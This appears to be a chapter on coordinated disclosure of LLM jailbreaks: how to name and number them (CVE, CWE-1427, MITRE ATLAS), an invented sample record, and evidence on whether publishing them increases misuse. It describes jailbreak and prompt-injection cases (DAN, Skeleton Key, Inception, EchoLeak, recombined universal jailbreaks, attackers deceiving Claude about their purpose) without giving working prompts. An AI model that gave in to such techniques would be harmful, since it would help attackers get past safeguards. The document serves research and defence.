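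If a model still misses the target when the date arrives, the finder can announce that the jailbreak exists, name the developers that have and haven't met the target, and give the measured success rates without posting a working prompt. Suppose Alder, Birch and Elm have brought the library jailbreak's success rate below 1% by day 45, but it still works on Cedar's chatbot in 30% of attempts. The three that finished should be free to say so. The sentence that reveals the murderer would stay private, but Cedar's customers would learn that its safeguards lag, and Cedar would have a good reason to finish.

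## Naming and numbering a jailbreak

If Alder, Birch and Elm want to announce that they have fixed the jailbreak and Cedar hasn't, they need a name for it. "The library jailbreak" is clear enough until somebody finds a second jailbreak that fits the same description.

Software security had the same problem in the 1990s. The CVE Program's *A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative* shows that in 1998 a dozen leading organisations each had a different name for a well-known flaw in phf, a web phone directory program. One called it "http_escshellcmd", another "#107–cgi-phf", and on Bugtraq it was "PHF Attacks–fun and games for the whole family". A company with two scanning tools couldn't easily tell whether both checked for the same flaw. CVE identifiers solved most of this problem for software, but jailbreaks still have no common list.

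### What a label is for

A label can identify one flaw, describe a class of techniques or attract attention. EchoLeak, a flaw that the security firm Aim announced in June 2025, has a label for each purpose. An email from a stranger could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, leak the recipient's private data without the recipient clicking on anything. "CVE-2025-32711" refers only to this flaw, "prompt injection" describes the class it belongs to, and "EchoLeak", the name Aim chose, attracts attention.

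Even a number can be ambiguous. CERT/CC notes that an identifier may refer to a report, a database entry or the flaw itself, which matters when one report contains several flaws. Its April 2025 notice, VU#667211, covers two jailbreaks. The person who reported the first called it "Inception". The second has no name, so anyone discussing it separately has to call it VU#667211.2.

### The rules for a CVE identifier

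The current rules are the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect on 25 August. A numbering authority is an organisation that may assign CVE identifiers, often for its own products. It first decides whether a vulnerability exists. A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data, or a set of conditions that lets somebody violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. Getting past a detection method that was bound to be imperfect does not normally count as a vulnerability.

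The authority then decides how many numbers to assign. Two flaws that the maker can fix independently should get separate numbers. A flaw that affects several products gets one number if they share the faulty code, as the many products with Log4Shell did, but products that share no code should get different numbers.

The maker usually gets the first chance to assign a flaw a number. If the flaw is already public and the maker declines to number it, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether it is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root has somebody else assign the number.

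**EchoLeak** is an easy case because private data could leave the customer's organisation. Microsoft fixed Copilot on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, but Microsoft publishes CVE identifiers even for flaws in its hosted services. GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a page in a European vulnerability database, lists a similar flaw in GitLab, a platform for storing code. An attacker could use prompt injection to copy a private discussion, and the record, CVE-2024-3303, lists the affected and fixed versions.

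In both cases the attack on the model led to an ordinary data leak. According to Keller's *No CVE, no problem?*, this is close to the test that the CVE Program's AI working group favoured in its early discussions. A prompt injection that exposes personal data can get a CVE number, but one that only evades detection generally can't. But the maker's policy also matters. OpenAI (2025) says in its CVE assignment policy that it will generally not reserve an identifier for a problem on its own servers, so the same flaw in ChatGPT might have gone without a number.

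**A jailbreak of a hosted model.** Suppose somebody gets ChatGPT to help with a weapon, without leaking anyone's data or interrupting the service. The finder could argue that the jailbreak should still get a number, because OpenAI forbids such help and violating a security policy is enough. This argument probably fails under the rule about imperfect detection, at least for classifiers, which are detectors. The rule applies less clearly to refusal training, though refusal training is just as imperfect. A specific fault in how the maker built the safeguard is an exception. For example, if a programming mistake switched off Alder's classifier every Sunday, that mistake should get a number.

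OpenAI is a numbering authority, and its policy excludes jailbreaks of its own models. Anthropic became one on 28 July 2026, according to Callahan's *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*, so it presumably gets to decide first whether a jailbreak of Claude receives a number. A developer therefore has the first say on whether a failure of its own safeguards is a vulnerability. A finder can challenge that decision. If the jailbreak is public, the Root must decide; otherwise, the finder has to go through a dispute procedure that begins with trying to reach agreement. This slightly favours finders who publish first, contrary to the purpose of coordinated disclosure.

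Confidential bounties create another obstacle, because an authority may not number a flaw that nobody intends to make public. A nerve agent jailbreak under a permanent NDA would be ineligible for that reason, even if the other rules allowed it. The August revision also requires authorities to offer a way to request a number without agreeing to terms that restrict publication of the record. An authority that fails to do so loses its right of first refusal.

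**A jailbreak of released weights.** Suppose a fifth company, Fir, lets libraries download its chatbot, and a jailbreak works on version 2.1 but not on 2.2. A public number would be useful because hundreds of libraries may be running the old version. Authorities are also supposed to number vulnerabilities that require people other than the maker to act, and Fir's files have fixed versions, whereas a hosted model can change overnight under the same name. But the rule about imperfect detection applies to Fir as well, so this jailbreak would probably not get a CVE identifier, even though it is the one for which an identifier would be most useful.

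NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends that outcome. It compares a jailbroken model to a database that runs a malicious query. The database works as designed, and the fault lies in the application that passed the query on. NVIDIA argues that assigning a CVE to a jailbreak only repeats that all models can be jailbroken. It would make an exception for a model deliberately poisoned during training, since the poisoned weights are a specific file that people can track.

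That is a fair objection to giving every hostile prompt a number. It is less convincing for Fir, because libraries can act on a record with the instruction "upgrade to 2.2". The comparison with databases is also imperfect, because developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and advertise how well this works, while nobody sells a database on the promise that it will refuse harmful queries.

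### What the CVE Program says about AI

The CVE Program has no general rule for or against numbering flaws in AI. A numbering authority cannot assign or refuse a number solely because the product uses AI. In October 2025, the working group told the CVE Board (2025) that most problems arise in the applications built on models, not in the models themselves. The group had drafted a playbook on which AI flaws should get numbers, and the Board was still discussing whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post.

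Since then the programme has focused on flaws that AI finds in other software. More than 700 people registered for a forum on the subject in July 2026, according to the CVE Program (2026). The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which leading AI companies could number the flaws they discover in other makers' products, so a company could number hundreds of these flaws without numbering any jailbreaks of its own models.

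Under the rules, an authority that can't reach a clear decision should assign a number, and the programme must consider revising its guidance if a consensus forms around a "vulnerability-like" issue. However, a consensus on jailbreaks would need the support of developers, who would then have to publish records of their own failures.

Making jailbreaks eligible for CVE identifiers would not always give a technique a single number. CERT/CC listed eight products affected by Inception. Copilot and ChatGPT could probably share a number, because Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models. The other six companies train their own models, so under the counting rule their products should get separate numbers. People would then need another label to show that all the records concerned one technique. In practice, Inception has no CVE identifier, and the CVE field in the machine-readable copy of CERT/CC's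 notice is empty.

### CWE, ATLAS and the AI flaw databases

Other lists do cover jailbreaks, but most record something broader than a single flaw. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) classifies the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. The hotel bug, for example, falls under CWE-639, which covers changing an identifier in a request to reach somebody else's record. Prompt injection is covered by CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. This entry applies when a product mixes outside material into a prompt in a way that leaves the model unable to tell a user's input from the developer's instructions.

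One flaw can have both a CVE identifier and a CWE class. In August 2026, GCVE listed CVE-2026-78379, a flaw in an Amazon toolkit for building AI agents. A crafted prompt could bypass the step where a person approves code before it runs. The record uses the wording of CWE-1427 to describe the weakness and includes an instruction to upgrade to version 0.8.5.

A jailbreak fits CWE-1427 only loosely, because the user may be overcoming what the model learned in training rather than an instruction in the prompt. A better class may be added, since Cisco reports that a CWE working group now reviews proposals for AI weaknesses.

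MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems, has a single entry for all jailbreaks, "LLM Jailbreak" (AML.T0054). A security team can use this entry to count its jailbreak incidents, but not to tell whether two of them involved the same jailbreak. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) comes closer to making that distinction because it accepts reports of individual flaws.

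| System | What one entry represents | How it would treat the library jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | One flaw in one product, or in shared code | Probably no entry |
| CERT/CC notes | A case, which may include several flaws | One note for all the affected chatbots |
| CWE | A kind of weakness | No entry of its own |
| MITRE ATLAS | A method of attack | Covered by the general entry for jailbreaks |
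| AVID | A vulnerability or hazard in an AI system | An entry of its own, if somebody reported it |
| AI Incident Database | An incident or hazard | An entry, most likely after a reader complained |

These systems don't translate easily into one another. Longpre and colleagues found that some classify reports by harm, others by the attacker's tactics and others by field, and that some groups had written their own lists of harms. Most reporting systems have a place to enter the model's name but no standard place for its version or for how the finder accessed the model. Even the CVE list is hard to search for attacks on models. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used a team of AI agents to find them in the records for 2021 to 2025.

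### Who names jailbreaks now

In practice, the first person to publish a jailbreak names it, and nobody has to check whether the technique is new or the name is already taken. Microsoft chose "Skeleton Key", and Anthropic chose "many-shot jailbreaking". Security companies also choose names. Tenable's *HackedGPT* grouped several ChatGPT flaws that could expose users' private data under one name. *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, August 2026) reported a technique that its researchers called "Cryptographic Context Injection".

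Some techniques therefore have more than one name. Microsoft had presented Skeleton Key at a conference as "Master Key" a few weeks before it used the new name. Security researchers had already given the name "Skeleton Key" in 2015 to malicious software that let intruders log in to Windows networks as any user, so a company that searches its records for it may find two unrelated threats. "Cryptographic Context Injection" is confusing in a different way, because "injection" suggests an attack on the user, while the headline describes a bypass of the model's guardrails.

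One name can also cover many different jailbreaks. From late 2022, ChatGPT users shared successive versions of a jailbreak called DAN ("Do Anything Now"), rewriting it as OpenAI blocked the old ones. A developer that said it had fixed DAN would have told readers very little. In June 2026, "the Fable 5 jailbreak" could mean Amazon's finding or the one a researcher had posted, which Anthropic said was not a jailbreak.

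That label also has the fault of naming only one model. Readers may assume that a jailbreak named after Fable 5 affects only Fable 5, even if nobody has tried it on other models. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) also names one product in its title, but it gives the jailbreak its own name, "Time Bandit". Three months later, CERT/CC titled its notice on Inception "Various GPT services", although the services it listed included Claude, Gemini and Grok. GPT is a general term for a type of model, but most people associate it with OpenAI.

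A company has an incentive to put a rival's name in the title of a jailbreak notice. The CVE Program limits this kind of promotion in its records. The affected product has a separate field, and the description may not contain advertising or credit anyone, although finders can be credited elsewhere in the record. Jailbreak notices could easily follow the same rules.

Descriptive names can help attackers as well as researchers. "Many-shot jailbreaking" is the most useful of these names to a researcher because it hints at how the technique works. An uninformative name like "Skeleton Key" is safer during an embargo, when people will mention the jailbreak in emails and calendars.

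### Heartbleed and Suggestive Bunny

Software flaws had brand names before jailbreaks did. In April 2014 the Finnish security company Codenomicon gave a flaw in OpenSSL, a component that protects much of the web's traffic, the name Heartbleed, a website and a logo of a bleeding heart. Newspapers covered the flaw for days, using that name rather than its identifier, CVE-2014-0160. Google had found the flaw independently, and for a short time the flaw had two CVE identifiers. The CVE Program kept the list of identifiers, so it could reject the second as a duplicate, but nobody has the authority to retire a jailbreak name such as "Master Key".

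Leigh Metcalf of CERT/CC warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *CERT/CC Aims to Tackle FUD with New CVE-Naming Bot* that "not every named vulnerability is a severe vulnerability" and that finders often use sensational names to publicize their work. In 2020 CERT/CC therefore built Vulnonym, a bot that gave each new CVE identifier a neutral nickname made of an adjective and a noun.

The bot needed a different pair of words for every flaw. SecurityWeek reported that it used the Cantor depairing function, which turns one whole number into two. For a number *z*, let *w* be the largest whole number for which *w*(*w* + 1)/2 is no more than *z*. The two results are then

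*b* = *z* − *w*(*w* + 1)/2 and *a* = *w* − *b*.

If *z* = 17, then *w* = 5, because 5 × 6/2 is 15 and 6 × 7/2 is 21, which is more than 17. So *b* = 2 and *a* = 3, and the bot would join adjective 3 to noun 2. No other value of *z* gives the same pair.

The mathematics guarantees that each name is unique, but not that it is neutral. One example, "Suggestive Bunny", appeared in the headline of Vumetric's *CERT/CC* (2020), and Ctrl.blog's *The entirely predictable problems with the Vulnonym naming scheme* complained that the bot produced sensational and ambiguous names of its own. A person could have prevented most of this by removing unsuitable words from the lists. Metcalf didn't expect researchers to give up their own brands, and said the experiment only tested whether people remember names better than numbers.

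It is much harder to establish whether a brand makes people patch faster. Heartbleed exposed passwords and encryption keys on a large part of the web, so it would probably have made the news under any name. Finders also tend to save logos for flaws they consider important, so comparing branded and unbranded flaws would make brands look more effective than they are. CERT/CC could have run a fair test by having its Vulnonym bot name a random half of new flaws and comparing how quickly people patched each half, but the bot named them all.

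Brand names are harder to justify for jailbreaks than for software vulnerabilities. Heartbleed's publicity reached thousands of administrators who each had to install a patch, whereas only perhaps a dozen developers need to know about a jailbreak of hosted models, and they can be told privately. A brand name might still shame a slow developer into acting, but a sober public notice could do the same.

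### A sample record

A jailbreak record should list separately whether the jailbreak worked and whether the company accepted that it was a vulnerability. The CERT Coordination Center notice on Inception mixes the two. It lists DeepSeek among the affected products, apparently because the jailbreak worked, but further down gives its status as "Not Affected", apparently because DeepSeek had replied that this was "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not a flaw in the system's architecture. The status of six other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, is "Unknown", although according to the notice various affected companies had changed their services.

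The record below is for the sentence that gets library chatbots to reveal the endings of novels. The companies, products and results are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | JB-1900-0042 |
| Nickname | Wooden Kite |
| Description | An added sentence gets a library chatbot to reveal endings that its developer trained it to withhold |
| Scope | Novels; nobody has tested films or plays |
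| First report | 5 October 2026 |
| Latest test | 19 November 2026, 300 attempts per product with the original sentence |
| Exact wording | Not public; CERT/CC and the affected developers have it |

| Entry | Product and access | Successes on 19 November | Fix status |
|---|---|---|---|
| JB-1900-0042.1 | Alder Chat 4.2, website | 0 of 300 | Classifier added on 14 October |
| JB-1900-0042.2 | Birch Reader 7, website | 0 of 300 | Retrained model released on 9 November |
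| JB-1900-0042.3 | Cedar Guide 3.1, phone app | 90 of 300 (30%) | None; Cedar disputes the severity |
| JB-1900-0042.4 | Elm Answers 5, website | 0 of 300 | Classifier added on 2 November |
| JB-1900-0042.5 | Fir 2.1, downloaded weights | 126 of 300 (42%) | Fixed in version 2.2; old copies still vulnerable |

The year 1900 marks the record as an example, a convention borrowed from the CVE Program. The main number identifies the technique and the suffixes identify the products, so readers can see that five companies have the same problem without the problem being named after any of them. CERT/CC would be a sensible body to assign the number, since it already numbers such cases and doesn't sell a chatbot. It could assign the number on the day of the first report, and the companies could then refer to the jailbreak in emails without describing it. The nickname is a random pair of words that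 somebody has checked for accidental jokes.

The record gives counts because a percentage alone doesn't show how many attempts it is based on. Results from 300 attempts can show that Alder, Birch and Elm meet a 1% limit, and that Cedar's true rate is probably between 25% and 35%.

Dates matter as much as versions because Alder's product was version 4.2 both before and after the company added its classifier, and only the date shows whether a tester used it with the classifier. When a developer releases a new model, somebody should run the original sentence again and add a row without changing the old results. With such a record for Inception, the researcher who complained in December 2026 that it still worked on Claude could have pointed to the last version that passed the test, or shown that nobody had run the test.

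## Whether public write-ups increase misuse

The record for Wooden Kite leaves out the exact wording of the library jailbreak because somebody might use it. That precaution assumes that publishing a jailbreak leads to misuse, which is hard to demonstrate. A malicious reader may have known the technique already, or might have found another one without the write-up. Publication can also prevent misuse if it gets the developer to fix the jailbreak sooner.

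### What to compare publication with

Suppose that while the sentence is secret, the few readers who know it use it on Alder's chatbot 10 times a day. Alder gives the private report a low priority and takes 60 days to fix the jailbreak, so these readers spoil 600 novels. If the finder posts the sentence instead, use rises to 50 times a day, but Alder is embarrassed into fixing the jailbreak in 6 days, so publication halves the total to 300. But if Alder would have fixed a privately reported jailbreak in 14 days, secrecy would have led to only 140 spoiled novels, and publication more than doubles the total.

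In general, suppose publication multiplies the daily rate of misuse by *k* and shortens the time to a fix from *T* days to *P* days. It reduces total misuse if *kP* is less than *T*, or

*k* < *T*/*P*.

In the example, *k* is 5, while *T*/*P* is 10 if Alder is slow and about 2.3 if it is prompt. The formula treats every misuse as equally bad and every fix as complete, so it is only a rough guide. But it shows that counting attacks after publication isn't enough to tell whether publication increases misuse, because the answer also depends on how much misuse there would have been anyway and how quickly the developer would have acted on a private report. Downloaded copies of Fir's old model will never be fixed, so publication can only add to their misuse.

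### Attacks on software before and after disclosure

Bilge and Dumitras (2012) studied part of this question for software in *Before We Knew It*, using records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security products. They took flaws that were already public, collected the malicious files that antivirus software had linked to each one, and searched old download records for the same files. If a file appeared before the flaw was public, attackers already knew about the flaw.

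"Before We Knew It", a study of zero-day attacks, found 18 software flaws that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. During that time, attacks using 15 of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers studied. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

The increase is real, but its size is uncertain. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards, so the two totals measure different things. They also had no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret. The spread of some attacks may have led to their disclosure, since an attack that is spreading quickly is more likely to be noticed and made public. These problems could explain a doubling, but probably only part of the largest increases.

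Attackers may also act faster when they expect a disclosure. In the two weeks before the flaw became public, attackers sent the file used to break into the security company RSA in 2011 to 15 organisations. An advance notice that names a developer and a publication date could, in principle, lead people who already know a jailbreak to act faster too.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, did have a comparison group. They recorded traffic to 14 honeypots, decoy computers that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact, during nine short periods between November 2002 and December 2003. They searched the traffic for attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws and found attacks on only 44. For each period, they subtracted the change in attacks on flaws that were still secret from the change in attacks on published flaws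 that had no patch. On average, publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day.

That figure appears to contain an error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, but the results table lists the change as a rise of 1.96 and includes it in the average. With the sign corrected, the estimated effect of publication falls to about 0.25 attacks a day, which is less than the standard error of 0.33 reported for the original estimate. A separate regression, which allows for lasting differences between flaws, gives an increase of 0.11. The study is therefore weak evidence of a small increase. It is also a poor guide to harm, because honeypots attract indiscriminate attacks and contain nothing of value.

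Patches also helped attackers. The first attack came an average of 16 days after publication if a flaw had a patch and 40 days if it didn't, probably because attackers could study the patch to work out the flaw. Hosted models mostly don't have this problem.

Attackers don't always need a flaw to be published before they can exploit it. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that 23% of the flaws on its list of known exploited vulnerabilities showed evidence of attacks on or before the day their CVE record appeared, compared with 29% in 2025. For the other flaws, the first known attack came after publication, but that doesn't prove publication caused it.

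### Published attack code and faster patches

Publishing a working jailbreak prompt is more like publishing code that exploits a software flaw than publishing a description of the flaw. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction* reports that detected attacks on a flaw increased fivefold when attack code came out.

Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* used data from nearly 500 organisations to study almost 60,000 software flaws published from 2017 to 2020. When attack code came out before the patch, attacks happened an average of 98 days earlier than when the patch came first. About a third of the flaws that attackers used had public attack code, and those flaws had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as the rest.

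The Cyentia Institute also tested whether publishing exploit code before a patch helped defenders, and concluded that it didn't. Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix a flaw when the code came first and 53 days when the patch came first. Security companies also took longer to produce the signatures that detect attacks.

These comparisons can't fully isolate the effect of the attack code, because people tend to write it for flaws that would attract more attacks anyway. Kenna Security, which sells software for deciding what to patch first, commissioned the research and supplied much of the data. The study also measured how quickly customers removed flaws from their own systems, whereas for a hosted model the important measure is how quickly the developer fixes the flaw.

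Defenders can use published code too. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) describes a tool that turns public attack code into rules for spotting attacks in a company's logs. For 33 of the 45 flaws in its evaluation, Python attack code was public a median of 22 days before anyone published a detection rule. Developers could similarly train a classifier on a published jailbreak, but they could also train it on a private copy.

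The best evidence for publication is that it makes vendors patch faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus and found that instant disclosure brought patches forward by almost 29 days. A later version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that disclosure raised the chance of a patch at any given moment nearly two and a half times. If a vendor would otherwise take 60 days, a patch 29 days sooner reduces total attacks only if publication multiplies the daily attack rate by less than about 1.9 (60/31). The increase found in the honeypot study was too uncertain to show whether a typical disclosure meets that condition.

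A recent case suggests that disclosing many more flaws need not lead to more attacks. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) examines the large US companies that received early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Compared with Chinese and Russian technology companies, which had no access, the US companies more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, but the number that attackers exploited did not change. The share exploited within a month fell by about two thirds from 1.4%, mainly because fewer of the flaws were already under attack when they became public.

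These companies were mostly finding flaws in their own products, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Mosk is therefore evidence that a maker can publish many more flaws without a matching rise in attacks, but not that outsiders can safely publish flaws the maker hasn't fixed. The study also can't show what would have happened if the companies had fixed the same flaws without publishing them.

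### Public jailbreaks that still work

Researchers can easily mistake published attack code for evidence of a real attack. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) describes a database that had recorded every entry in a public archive of attack code as an attack. By that count, attackers had exploited 458 flaws before disclosure. When the researchers reclassified the entries as published code, the number fell to 86.

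Discussions of jailbreaks can confuse evidence that a technique is available with evidence that malicious people have used it, that their use did harm, or that publication caused the harm. Most of the public evidence concerns availability.

*Do Anything Now* (2024), by Shen and colleagues, is the best-known collection of public jailbreaks, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It gathered 1,405 prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. The researchers identified 131 communities of related prompts and 28 accounts that had kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. Five prompts succeeded in 95% of tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days. The researchers could see how long a prompt stayed online, but not how many people used it or what they asked for.

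Public jailbreaks have continued to work on some newer models. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek's R1 failed all 50 tests when researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried common jailbreak prompts on it. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reported that the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request made directly, but that a jailbreak someone had shared on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked on it every time without changes.

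The three researchers, who work for FAR.AI, used DeepSeek's own online service, which DeepSeek could have protected with a new classifier. In this case, publication seems to have kept a working jailbreak available without leading to a fix. If the December 2026 complaint about Claude is accurate, CERT/CC's public notice on Inception didn't lead to a lasting fix there either.

FAR.AI's July comparison of four models shows that how well a model resists known jailbreaks depends heavily on its developer. Only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Testers broke known jailbreaks into parts, and software recombined the parts into several hundred thousand prompts. The testers counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. According to the technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the software found 63 universal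 jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When experts guided the search, the totals rose to 385 and 231.

Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For the two stronger models, FAR.AI estimated that an attacker using its software would have to spend more than $14,000. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that some of the successful jailbreaks used parts that anyone could find in about fifteen minutes in public forums and code repositories. Public knowledge was therefore enough to get past some developers' safeguards but not others'. The stronger models can still be jailbroken, though. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

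### Misuse by hackers and terrorists

Developers can see who uses their models, so their threat reports are a better source on actual misuse. *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, examines how government-backed hackers used Gemini and gives the clearest evidence linking misuse to published jailbreaks. In a handful of cases, hackers copied public jailbreak prompts into Gemini and added their own requests, such as one for a tool to overload websites. Gemini refused the harmful requests. Malicious people do try published jailbreaks, but these attempts caused no known harm.

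A more serious case had no clear link to publication. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and broken into a few. The hackers got past the safeguards partly by lying about the purpose of the work. Anthropic did not trace this approach to a published jailbreak, and experienced hackers could easily have thought of it themselves.

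Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite reports that Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to help them repair weapons, design new explosive devices and plan attacks. Some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite another report that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks for hacking. They don't say where either group learned its techniques, whether the jailbroken models gave useful help, or whether anyone was hurt as a result.

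| Evidence | Was the technique public? | Malicious use | Harm | Link between publication and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues' collection | Yes | Not measured | Not measured | None tested |
| Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1 | Probably | Not measured | Not measured | None tested |
| FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Yes | Not measured | Not measured | None tested |
| FAR.AI's comparison of four models | Some of the parts were | Not measured | Not measured | None tested |
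| Hackers' attempts on Gemini | Yes | Yes | None known | No harm to explain |
| Espionage using Claude | Not stated | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| Boko Haram | Not stated | Reported | Not established | None reported |
| Russian cybercriminals | Not stated | Reported | Not stated | None reported |

None of these cases shows that a particular write-up led to harm that would not otherwise have happened, but they don't show that write-ups are harmless either. A developer may not recognize a jailbreak that works, so its reports probably overrepresent failed attempts. A criminal who uses a downloaded model leaves no record with the developer.

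### Reasons to expect little extra misuse

Publication should matter less if a jailbreak is easy to rediscover. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, FAR.AI's staff needed about 15 minutes to use the public jailbreak and about 45 minutes to develop one that worked almost as well, so publication saved skilled testers about half an hour on that model.

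A public write-up might help an unskilled person much more than a skilled one, because someone who would give up after an hour of refusals can still copy a prompt. The benefit to attackers also grows as safeguards improve. A published universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 would save readers about $58, by FAR.AI's estimate, while one for Fable 5 could save them more than $14,000. The argument that attackers would find a jailbreak anyway is therefore strongest for weakly protected models, where a determined attacker hardly needs a write-up.

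Easy rediscovery also weakens the case for publishing. If an attacker can find a second jailbreak in 45 minutes, forcing the developer to fix the first prevents little misuse. Anyone who argues that publication is harmless because jailbreaks are everywhere must also accept that getting one fixed does little good. The main benefit of publishing would then be to show the public that the safeguards are weak, which might persuade the developer to improve them as a whole.

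Another argument is that developers of hosted models can fix a published jailbreak before many people use it. They can act quickly, as Anthropic did after the Amazon report, though it was under government pressure and the technique was still private. But even a few days may be too long if a prompt is ready to use. React2Shell, a serious flaw in web software, was announced on 3 December 2025, and *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope* (2026) recorded its first attack traffic on 5 December. Over the following month, one group of sensors received an average of 35,195 attack-related events a day. Jailbreaks may spread more slowly, because attackers can scan the internet automatically for vulnerable servers but not for people who want to make a weapon.

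A jailbreak may also give attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models could do everything the Amazon technique had got Fable 5 to do, so publishing the technique might have led to many attempts but almost no additional harm. How much a jailbreak adds depends on the model and the subject. Struppek and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding when jailbroken, but their test did not measure how much its answers would help someone carry out a real attack.

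Evidence from software suggests that publishing a working prompt before a fix probably increases the number of attempts at misuse. Nobody has measured how many of those attempts lead to serious harm, or how much sooner AI developers fix jailbreaks because of publicity. Until somebody measures both, it makes sense to be most careful with jailbreaks that are hard to find, still work and give dangerous help that is unavailable elsewhere. Much less care is needed with a prompt that gets a model to swear and has been on a popular forum for a year.

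### A study using developers' logs

Developers could answer much of this question from their own logs by searching for each jailbreak that has a dated write-up, including reworded versions. For example, DeepSeek could count how many accounts tried the old V3.2 jailbreak on V4-Pro in the weeks before and after FAR.AI's announcement of 11 May 2026.

The developer should use the same detection software before and after publication. If it trained a classifier on the published prompt and then counted the classifier's alerts, attempts would appear to rise because it had started looking for them. Bilge and Dumitras partly solved this problem by searching old records for files that antivirus companies identified only later. A developer can search its old conversations the same way if it still has them. If it normally deletes them after a month, it would have to save the counts before publication.

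The study also needs a comparison group of jailbreaks that remain private, like the secret flaws in the honeypot study. A popular new model might attract more attempts of every kind, and without this group researchers would wrongly attribute the increase to the write-up. The private jailbreaks should be about as old, severe and easy to use as the published ones. The invented results below show the calculation.

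| | Accounts in the four weeks before | Accounts in the four weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published jailbreaks, all attempts | 40 | 900 | +860 |
| Private jailbreaks, all attempts | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Published jailbreaks, serious misuse | 4 | 9 | +5 |
| Private jailbreaks, serious misuse | 5 | 6 | +1 |

Publication raised the number of accounts that tried the jailbreak from 10 to 860, but the number that seriously misused it rose only from 1 to 5. Most of the other new accounts might belong to curious readers, journalists and researchers repeating the write-up's example. Critics of publication could accurately say that attempts rose more than twentyfold, and defenders that nearly all the new attempts were harmless.

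Counting accounts is better than counting attempts because one person can send thousands of prompts. In the React2Shell study, a single source caused such a large spike at one group of sensors that the researchers treated it as an outlier. Account counts are imperfect too, since a criminal may open several accounts, but they are harder to inflate by accident.

The developer should also count successful misuse by any technique. If people who already misused the model switch from an old jailbreak to a newly published one, attempts with the new one will rise while total misuse stays the same. Honest researchers in Mosk's study made a similar switch. Those who had searched only the code of companies with Mythos access reported 57% fewer flaws in that code after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. People looking for a weak model can switch between models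 as easily, so several developers would have to take part in the count, including some whose models the write-up didn't name.

A single write-up won't provide enough cases of serious misuse to show whether publication increases it. If a jailbreak normally leads to two cases in a month, four or more will occur by chance about 14% of the time, so a doubling after one write-up is weak evidence. Across twenty write-ups, the expected number would be 40, and chance would be very unlikely to produce 80. The Frontier Model Forum could combine its members' counts without sharing customers' conversations.

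The comparison would still be unfair if finders chose to publish the jailbreaks that attackers were already using. A coordinator could avoid this by choosing publication dates at random. For example, it could publish a random half of the write-ups as soon as every developer had fixed the jailbreaks and the rest two months later, and compare misuse of the two groups in the meantime. This would be reasonable only for jailbreaks that give minor help. Nobody should publish a prompt for making a nerve agent as an experiment, so this method couldn't measure the effect of publishing the most dangerous jailbreaks.

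A second experiment could measure the benefit. For minor jailbreaks, the coordinator could randomly give developers either 30 or 60 days before publication and record when each one deployed a fix that met an agreed success rate. If developers with 30 days finished much sooner, shorter deadlines speed up fixes. If both groups took about 20 days, the threat of publication had little effect. Together, the two experiments would give rough values for *k*, *T* and *P*.

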